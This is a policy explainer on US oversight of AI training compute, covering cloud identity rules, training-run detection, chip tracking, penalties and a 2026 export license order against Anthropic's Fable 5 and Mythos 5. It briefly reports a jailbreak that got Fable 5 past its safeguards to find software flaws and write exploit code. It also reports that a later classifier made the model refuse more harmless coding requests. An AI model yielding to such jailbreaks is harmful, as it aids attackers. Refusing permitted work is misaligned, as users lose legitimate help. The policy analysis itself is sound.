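The provider would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects its model's weights. It would also describe any theft of weights or similar security failure in the past four years. The provider would have to get most of this information from the customer.

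### A rental of 8,192 chips

Suppose a foreign firm signs a contract on March 1 to rent 8,192 H100-class chips from a foreign reseller of an American provider. It trains a model for 60 days, from March 15 to May 14. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization, the training compute is:

8,192 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table shows what the proposal would require. The last column assumes that Commerce had set the reporting threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

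| Party | Identity checks | Report on the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firm | Gives the reseller its details and those of its beneficial owners, and tells it about new owners | Supplies the figures on the run and its security practices |
| Foreign reseller | Verifies the firm and its owners before opening the account, logs IP addresses and keeps the records | Reports to the American provider by March 16 |
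| American provider | Obtains the reseller's written program and certifies it to Commerce every year | Passes the report to Commerce by March 31 |
| Commerce Department | Can demand the reseller's program within ten days | Can ask follow-up questions, which the provider must answer within 15 days |

Even in this version, Commerce might not hear about the run until 16 days after it began. That would still leave more than six weeks to ask questions.

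With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, nobody would have to report the run. The proposal left the threshold to later notices, but Biden's order had set an interim test that required both 10²⁶ operations and a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The firm's run uses about a sixth of that many operations, and its 8,192 chips reach about 8 percent of that speed. Even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform only 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, so the reseller could tell from the contract alone that it had nothing to report.

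The missed run would use more than five times the compute that DeepSeek's figures imply for pretraining V3, and nearly as much as the usual estimate for GPT-4. A firm could also extend the run by renting the same number of chips from six resellers in turn, copying its weights from one to the next. The total would slightly exceed 10²⁶ operations, but each reseller would see only a sixth of it and could honestly say it knew of no reportable run.

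A lower threshold would catch the single rental, but not every version of the split one. Basing the threshold on the rental itself, for example the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, would help. A reseller could apply that test without knowing what the customer was doing, and Commerce could add up one customer's rentals from several resellers. Some of the reports would concern weather forecasting or drug research, but there can't be many foreign customers who rent thousands of top-end chips for weeks.

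### The objections

BIS estimated that the rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low estimate was 25 providers, and its high estimate of 1,837 also counted every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. BIS expected companies to spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and starting a program, then 91 hours a year updating and certifying it.

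The four companies that BIS thought dominate the market could easily absorb those hours, but a small web host might struggle to. The time also grows with the number of customers. BIS allowed 20 minutes to identify and verify each one, so a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would need about 17 full-time employees for that alone, unless it automated the work. BIS put the government's cost at $409,200, but the inputs it printed beside that figure multiply to just over $1 million.

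i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told BIS that the requirements were far more burdensome than it recognized. It also complained that companies would have no safe harbor, meaning a set of steps that guarantees compliance. The exemption program doesn't really meet this complaint, since a provider has to apply for it and Commerce can revoke it at any time.

**Privacy.** As i2Coalition pointed out, a provider may have to collect information from all its customers, including Americans, to find out which ones are foreign. BIS's preamble says providers would collect basic details from every prospective customer, but the rule itself requires them only from foreigners. Either way, providers would hold a lot of personal data that could attract hackers. BIS believed that many providers already collected these details, and its proposal would limit who can see them.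 BIS asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete Americans' data, but did not propose requiring it. The intrusion seems out of proportion to the risk for someone who rents a small server to host a website.

Some companies warned Commerce as early as 2021 that identification rules would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. This is plausible for ordinary servers, which are available almost everywhere. It is harder to find another provider with 8,192 advanced chips and a fast network between them, though the data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East show that it is possible. A rule that applied only to American providers would push some large customers toward those data centers.

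**False identities.** Commenters also said that skilled hackers would get around the checks. They are probably right about small accounts, which people can open with stolen documents. A shell company could divide its shares among five people with 20 percent each, so that none met the ownership test, and BIS would have to show that one of them controlled it. Large rentals are harder to disguise. At the price Heim and Koessler used for rented compute, the 60-day run would cost about $12 million. A provider can reasonably ask where that much money comes from, and a false answer gives investigators a lead.

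Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* notes that the program resembles the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same comparison to defend its proposal. The banks' experience shows that large companies can run such checks at scale. But a bank can see the payments it handles, whereas a cloud provider usually doesn't look at what its customers run. The checks also haven't ended money laundering, even though banks file millions of reports on suspicious activity every year.

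On balance, the case for identity checks is strong for large rentals and weak for small ones. Egan and Heim's design, which would require checks only above a compute threshold, would avoid most of the cost and nearly all of the intrusion. It would do little about hackers, the reason for Trump's order, because they need few chips.

### Where the proposal stands

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, and apparently never finished it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no sign of a final version or formal withdrawal had appeared by early December 2026. The rule therefore does not require American cloud providers to run an identification program or report foreign training runs.

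Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports, but it didn't affect his own 2021 order. Commerce could still finalize the rules on identity checks and special measures under that order. It might also keep some of the duties on resellers, because the 2021 order covers foreigners who sublet cloud services. Commerce would need a new order or a different law to require reports on training.

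### Using export controls instead

Since 2025 the government has relied more on export controls, which let it ask about customers when it licenses the chips. On May 13, 2025, BIS issued its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It concerns training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A license may be necessary in three situations:

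- Someone ships advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for such a company.
- A provider that already has the chips transfers them to a new user or use, knowing that they will train such models.
- An American supports the training in some other way, for example by working on it under a contract.

The statement applies only if the person knows the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so a cloud provider that rents chips to a Chinese company for an ordinary chatbot could conclude that it needs no license. The statement also refers to where a company is headquartered but doesn't mention parent companies, so it is unclear how it treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

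The policy statement still puts pressure on companies. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the statement, though not a regulation, puts exporters on notice, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. BIS also threatened to restrict foreign companies' access to American technology by putting them on its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule.

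Companion guidance told exporters that, when checking buyers, they should look more closely at any data center able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The cluster in the example would be right at that level, since Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and 1,024 of them would draw up to about 10.4 megawatts. But exporters make these checks when the chips are sold, and the foreign firm may not rent them until a year later.

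In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first attached conditions about customers to licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese buyers. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell H200s and weaker chips to China. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. The buyer has to screen its customers rigorously and limit rentals so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them.

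A data center in China that buys H200s under this rule has to know who its customers are, but an American cloud provider has no comparable duty toward its foreign customers. BIS says it will check the certifications, but it would have trouble verifying who uses a machine inside China.

The rule also leaves the rental gap open elsewhere. A Chinese company that wants to put advanced chips in its own data center in Malaysia needs a license, which BIS refuses by default, but it can usually rent the same chips from a Malaysian data center without one. Commerce drafted a broader rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, which could have let it attach screening conditions to foreign data centers generally. It withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

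### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close the gap directly. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it now regulates exports, including by requiring licenses. Remote access means that a foreign person uses an item over a network from another location. According to Freshfields, the person must also have been at least negligent about whether this was happening.

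The proposed Remote Access Security Act names no countries or chips, so nothing would change for cloud customers until BIS wrote rules, which could be broad or narrow. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports it, therefore overstates the bill's effect by saying that foreign adversaries could no longer access chips they are barred from buying.

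Those rules could cover the 8,192-chip rental even if a foreign company owned the data center, as long as the chips were subject to American export law. They would also indirectly bring back customer identification, because if a Chinese company needed a license to rent advanced chips, every provider would have to find out which of its customers were Chinese and check who owned those that said they were not. The bill would be less useful for learning about training by companies from friendly countries, because BIS would have little reason to restrict them.

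Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version in December 2025. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports closing the gap but argues in its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. A provider could redesign its service to fall outside the definition.

An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate in 2024. The current one was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July 2026, when Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill. It appears not to have passed since. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

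## Detecting large training runs

A cloud provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer does with the chips. A firm that rents 8,192 chips could be training a model, serving one to millions of users, or forecasting the weather. A developer that owns its chips has no outside provider. A government that doesn't want to depend on developers' own reports therefore needs other ways to detect large training runs, and few of the proposed methods are ready to use.

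| Method | Who observes | What it can show | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and equipment records | Cloud provider | The most compute a customer could have used | In use for billing; no US rule requires reports to the government |
| Software that classifies jobs from chip readings | Cloud provider | Whether chips are probably training a model | Tested on up to eight chips at a time |
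| Probe on a chip's power cable | Inspector on site | The same | Tested on one chip |
| Power meter for a whole data center | Inspector | Whether the load has the rhythm of training | Tested in simulation only |
| Satellite images, permits and chip sales | Anyone | Roughly how much compute a site holds | In use by researchers and private firms |
| Logged weights and random inspections | Inspector | Whether a declared run is the one that took place | On paper |
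| Location check from signal delay | Chipmaker or government | That a chip is within a certain distance | Software exists; no government requires it |

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers already measure a lot about their customers' jobs to bill for them and keep the machines running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed using these measurements in regulation. Providers would keep records, check what customers declare and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Six commercial providers told them they often already collect the necessary technical data.

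The simplest record is the bill, which lists the type of chip, the number and the hours. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days could perform at most 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If counters inside the chips show that they averaged 40 percent of peak speed, the total falls to about 2.1 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The total is still only an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have split the time among several jobs.

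Network traffic helps identify which chips are working on the same job, because chips that constantly exchange data probably are. It also helps distinguish training from serving. In training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and combine their results before the next step. They stay busy together for weeks, with heavy, regular traffic among them and little to or from the internet. When a company serves a model, requests arrive at irregular times, smaller groups of chips answer them separately, and data flows in and out all day.

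Training also draws power differently from serving. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of the available power unused at its peaks, because the chips drew their maximum at the same moments, while serving left about 21 percent. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training loads can also drop from nearly full power toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent within seconds and recover just as fast.

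None of this requires the provider to read the customer's data or code, but not reading them limits what it can learn. A provider could check a rule about total compute, but not whether Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biology models applied, because that depended on what was in the training data.

### How accurately software can recognize training

In a promising early result, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud, where software and hardware vary much more. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if every false alarm went to a regulator.

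In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a broader test. Every second, they recorded nine measurements from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered training, serving and unrelated work such as video rendering, on nine chip models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches. It caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of everything else. It works partly because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as just processing it.

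With those error rates, a larger share of alarms will be false when most jobs are not training runs. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs. The software would catch 49 of them and also flag 29 other jobs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. The provider could ask customers about doubtful cases. It could also monitor jobs for longer than 30 seconds, but a job that resembles training for some ordinary reason will probably continue to resemble it.

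The test was also very small by frontier standards. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with up to eight chips and a total of about 117 chip-hours, which a 20,000-chip cluster uses in 21 seconds. Their method depends on readings that have not been falsified. A cloud provider can take these itself, but a regulator checking a developer's own machines would rely on software the developer controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

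An inspector could instead use a sensor to detect training from a chip's power use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. They could distinguish training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in their classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the algorithm adjusts the weights. This is good evidence that the signal exists, but it comes from one chip running fairly small models. A regulator would need physical access to the machines and probably staff on site.

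Putting one meter on the whole building would be much more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the rhythm of training in power draw. About once a second, the chips finish a round of calculation and exchange results, and their power draw falls by roughly 30 percent. The software follows this rhythm even as its pace changes. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

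A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by accumulating evidence over many periods, and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. However, they had no recordings from a real data center. They based the simulated training on published measurements but had to design the simulated serving largely themselves. The meter detects a rhythm, so other repetitive work, such as processing a huge batch of documents, could also set it off.

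All three teams also tested attempts to disguise training. Disguise sometimes lowered the detection rate a lot, though it usually made training slower or less efficient. The detection methods seem best suited to checking an operator's declaration alongside other evidence, and none is strong enough to be the only safeguard against an operator determined to cheat.

They also work best when a large run takes place in one location rather than being split among providers or sites. Later training is harder to recognize because generating attempts in reinforcement learning uses the same kind of computation as serving a model to users, and may need less concentrated hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and serving may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. A provider that detects no large run therefore can't rule out that a customer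 is building a dangerous model.

### Watching data centers from outside

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in data centers they own. The cloud provider and the customer are then the same company, so its records are another form of self-reporting. Outsiders therefore have to start by examining the physical data center.

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how it estimates their power and chips. Its researchers find a site through news reports or by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to work out how much power the computers inside can draw. They then infer the type and number of chips, partly from data on companies' chip purchases.

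Paper records can also reveal a data center before it is finished. Local governments publish air-quality permits for backup generators, which usually show how much power a site might need, and grid operators sometimes announce large new electricity customers. Companies often change their plans, so the researchers check these records against newer images.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. It thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

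Estimates of a data center's power use are accurate enough to help identify sites that could support large training runs. Suppose researchers estimate that a data center's computers draw 100 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and other equipment, so the site could hold about 69,000 of them. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Even if the power estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4, they could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still above the American threshold.

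Nobody can tell from satellite images of a data center whether a large training run took place there. Epoch AI's *data centers* describes these sites as places where companies may experiment with, train or deploy models. The company using the chips may not own them, and rental agreements are often secret. A regulator could still use the images to decide where to send an inspector, or to challenge a company that hasn't reported an obviously reportable cluster.

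Epoch AI's database is also missing many sites. Epoch AI calculated that it had found 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, by comparing the sites in the database with its estimates of worldwide chip sales. Smaller data centers are easy to overlook. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Coverage is best in the United States, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China. The private firm SemiAnalysis sells similar estimates to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

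### Logging a model's weights

To find out what happened inside a data center, an inspector needs evidence from the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for this, named after a language model from DeepMind. It would let an inspector check a developer's account of a training run without having watched the run. The system would work as follows:

1. Chip-producing countries keep track of who owns each data-center chip, from the factory onward, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.
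2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights that it holds. The owner keeps this copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at various stages. It gives the inspector hashes of these records, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
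4. The inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. This can happen at the data center or at a neutral site.
5. The developer identifies the training run behind each hash. The inspector tests this claim by having short stretches of the training repeated and comparing the resulting weights with the recorded ones.
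6. If the transcript holds up, the inspector uses it to check whether the run followed the rules, for example on total compute or the type of data.

The idea depends on weights being almost unique to the data and settings used to train them. To hide a violation, a developer would have to invent an innocent training history that led to the same weights. Shavit thinks it plausible that this would be very difficult, but has not proved it.

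Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose the limit is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly uses twice that. Only weights logged after the run passes the limit are evidence of a violation. If the developer spreads this second half over a year, it needs at least 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of its stock. If each chip logs its weights every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 percent chance of logging them at least once in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then 0.04 × 0.95, or 3.8 percent. The chance that 60 inspections over the year all miss is:

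0.962⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

Sixty inspections a year would have about a 90 percent chance of catching the developer. A lower limit would require more inspections, because a smaller run needs fewer chips. With a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to check 771 chips a year. Shavit estimated that catching a run of that size anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Ten times as many chips would require about ten times as many inspections.

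Nobody has built the system, and several parts of it remain unsolved. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Repeating a training run doesn't produce exactly the same weights, because of small variations in how the hardware calculates, so the inspector has to allow some difference without accepting a fake. Developers also won't hand over their data and weights, so someone would have to repeat the training in a way that keeps both secret.

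The firmware also couldn't distinguish chips training models from chips doing exempt work, such as climate modeling. The classifiers tested in 2026 make this problem look more manageable, provided they work on large clusters.

### Chip location and the Chip Security Act

Shavit's inspections would be useless if the developer's chips were in another country under someone else's name. Checking a chip's location is simpler than checking what it does. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a digital signature that only it should be able to produce. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away, since the signal travels both ways. For a server in Singapore, that would rule out China. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a detour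 or a busy network also causes delay.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from communication delays. Customers would choose whether to install it, so it would be useful for a company tracking its own equipment but much less useful for catching smugglers.

The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of check on exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March 2026 version, which would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. Location signals are one option, but "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would also count. This is looser than a House committee's description of the bill as requiring location verification, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act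 to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that audits should be random or at very short notice, as otherwise the owner could move things before the auditors arrive.

Companies would also have to report suspected diversion of their chips. The bill wouldn't force them to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and the commerce secretary could waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version by 42 votes to 0.

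The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster isn't a neutral witness, but the software Nvidia built makes it hard to believe that a rough location check is infeasible. It is less clear how well such a check would resist tampering by a smuggler who has the chip.

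Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by December 4, 2026, to attach the bill to the annual defense act with few changes. The bill was not yet law, but if it passes that month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

Even then, the act would do little to reveal training runs. It covers chips that go to foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to an American developer's data center in Texas. It would also check only where a chip is, not what it is doing. It would help oversight of training mainly by making it harder to build up hidden stocks of chips abroad.

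### Secrecy and surveillance

Developers have good reason to worry about who measures their work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. An inspector's probe that takes ten million readings a second could leak valuable secrets. A meter on the whole building that takes two readings a second probably reveals much less, and Kimpson and colleagues found that this rate was enough in their simulations.

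Sharing only totals is safer still. For a rule based on compute, a regulator mainly needs the number of chips, the hours, the estimated FLOP and whether the job was probably training. The provider could calculate these and keep the detailed readings to itself. Even a total can be sensitive, because rivals would value knowing that a developer has just finished its largest run. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models, so a customer might reasonably object to their analyzing its jobs more closely than billing requires. Heim and colleagues propose that providers state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it.

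Confidential computing could eventually reduce the need for trust. Some chips already on sale, including the H100, have a protected mode that shields code and data from the machine's owner. In principle, a developer could use this mode to prove one fact about a job, such as which tests it ran, without revealing anything else. Nobody has shown that this works for a frontier training run.

Foreign buyers worry instead that American chips will send information to the United States. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims. Buyers would more easily accept a location check that shows only whether a chip is in an approved country than one that records its exact position.

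For the few cloud customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model, a regulator could sensibly start with total compute and look closer only when the total conflicts with what the developer has declared. If a developer reports a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its provider's records suggest that the same chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator would know to ask that company about the difference, which may have an innocent explanation, such as several smaller jobs.

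## Enforcing the rules

A regulator who finds that a developer's figures conflict with its cloud provider's records can ask for an explanation, but the request has little force unless the developer can be penalized for refusing to answer. The table gives the maximum penalties under the three laws most likely to apply, with civil amounts at their 2025 level. The last column shows how long Anthropic would take to earn the amount of the largest fixed fine in each row.

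| Law | Civil penalty per violation | Criminal penalty for willful violations | Time to earn the largest fixed fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | None, though the government can ask a court to order compliance | $10,000 and one year in prison; general sentencing law raises a company's fine to $200,000 | Under two minutes |
| IEEPA | $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years in prison | About eight minutes |
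| Export Control Reform Act | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million and 20 years in prison | About eight minutes |

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33 billion in the first nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter, or roughly $180 million a day.

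The fixed amounts understate the risk under IEEPA and export law, because the government can count each transaction as a separate violation. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei without licenses, which was the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own at the time. Anthropic would earn that much in less than two days. The prison terms probably worry executives more, though prosecutors would have to prove that a violation was willful, whereas BIS can impose a civil fine for an honest mistake.

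BIS can also bar American firms from supplying a company, as it did in April 2018 with ZTE, a Chinese telecom manufacturer that had broken an earlier settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks, and in July it paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted.

Most duties proposed for AI companies carry no penalty yet because they aren't binding. A developer that ignored a mandatory BIS survey could face prosecution under the Defense Production Act, but one that declines voluntary testing breaks no law. Commerce also hasn't finished its rule under IEEPA requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. If it had, a provider that rented out $12 million of computing without the required checks could owe up to $24 million.

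### The license order of June 12, 2026

The government's most forceful action against a frontier developer didn't begin with a violation. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

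Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license even though the published rules don't require one. Nvidia received one in 2022. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model to any destination or giving access to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to a copy obtained by Bloomberg. It included instructions for applying and threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

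Formally, this left Anthropic free to serve Americans. But under the deemed-export rule, a foreign engineer's use of Fable 5 in Seattle counts as an export, just as a customer's use in Paris does. The regulations treat permanent residents and some refugees like citizens, so Anthropic would have had to know each user's immigration status as well as nationality. Email addresses, credit cards and IP addresses reveal neither. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many people use a model through software their employer has connected to it, and Anthropic may never learn who they are.

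The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available. It had no safe alternative that evening, since even an accidental release to a foreign user could have been a violation.

### The reported jailbreak

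Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The letter gave no details. The apparent trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

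Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted mostly of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It said these flaws were minor and already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by statute.

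Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable 5 had given the researchers something other models could not. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

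The government has defended its judgment without publishing the evidence. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", as quoted by S&P Global (2026). Kessler said the government had assessed the model's risks itself, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but BIS doesn't need their approval to tell a company that it must apply.

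### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on the Monday after the shutdown and were in contact with them almost every day. The restrictions were lifted in two steps.

In a June 26 letter, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could vet a short list of organizations that run critical infrastructure, which they couldn't do with Fable 5's users.

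Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. According to his letter, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic described more specific promises in its own announcement, including earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and computing power for joint research.

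Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's view of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the order, but CAISI has not published its own assessment.

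The settlement didn't remove the threat, because Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The letter also didn't cover other developers, who had watched a competitor lose its best product for almost three weeks.

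### The dispute over legality

Commerce relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the strongest analysis of the limits of these powers, identifies several problems.

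The act covers commodities, software and technology, and it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Commerce didn't specify what Fable 5 was necessary for. It also treated answering a user's query over the internet as releasing the model, although the user receives only the output. BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when Lutnick sent the letter. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because BIS was thought to lack this power, though courts usually give little weight to what an unenacted bill implies about an existing law.

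The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those countries' intelligence services, but found no precedent for using the regulation to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The license requirement applied, for example, to a Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to rewrite an email.

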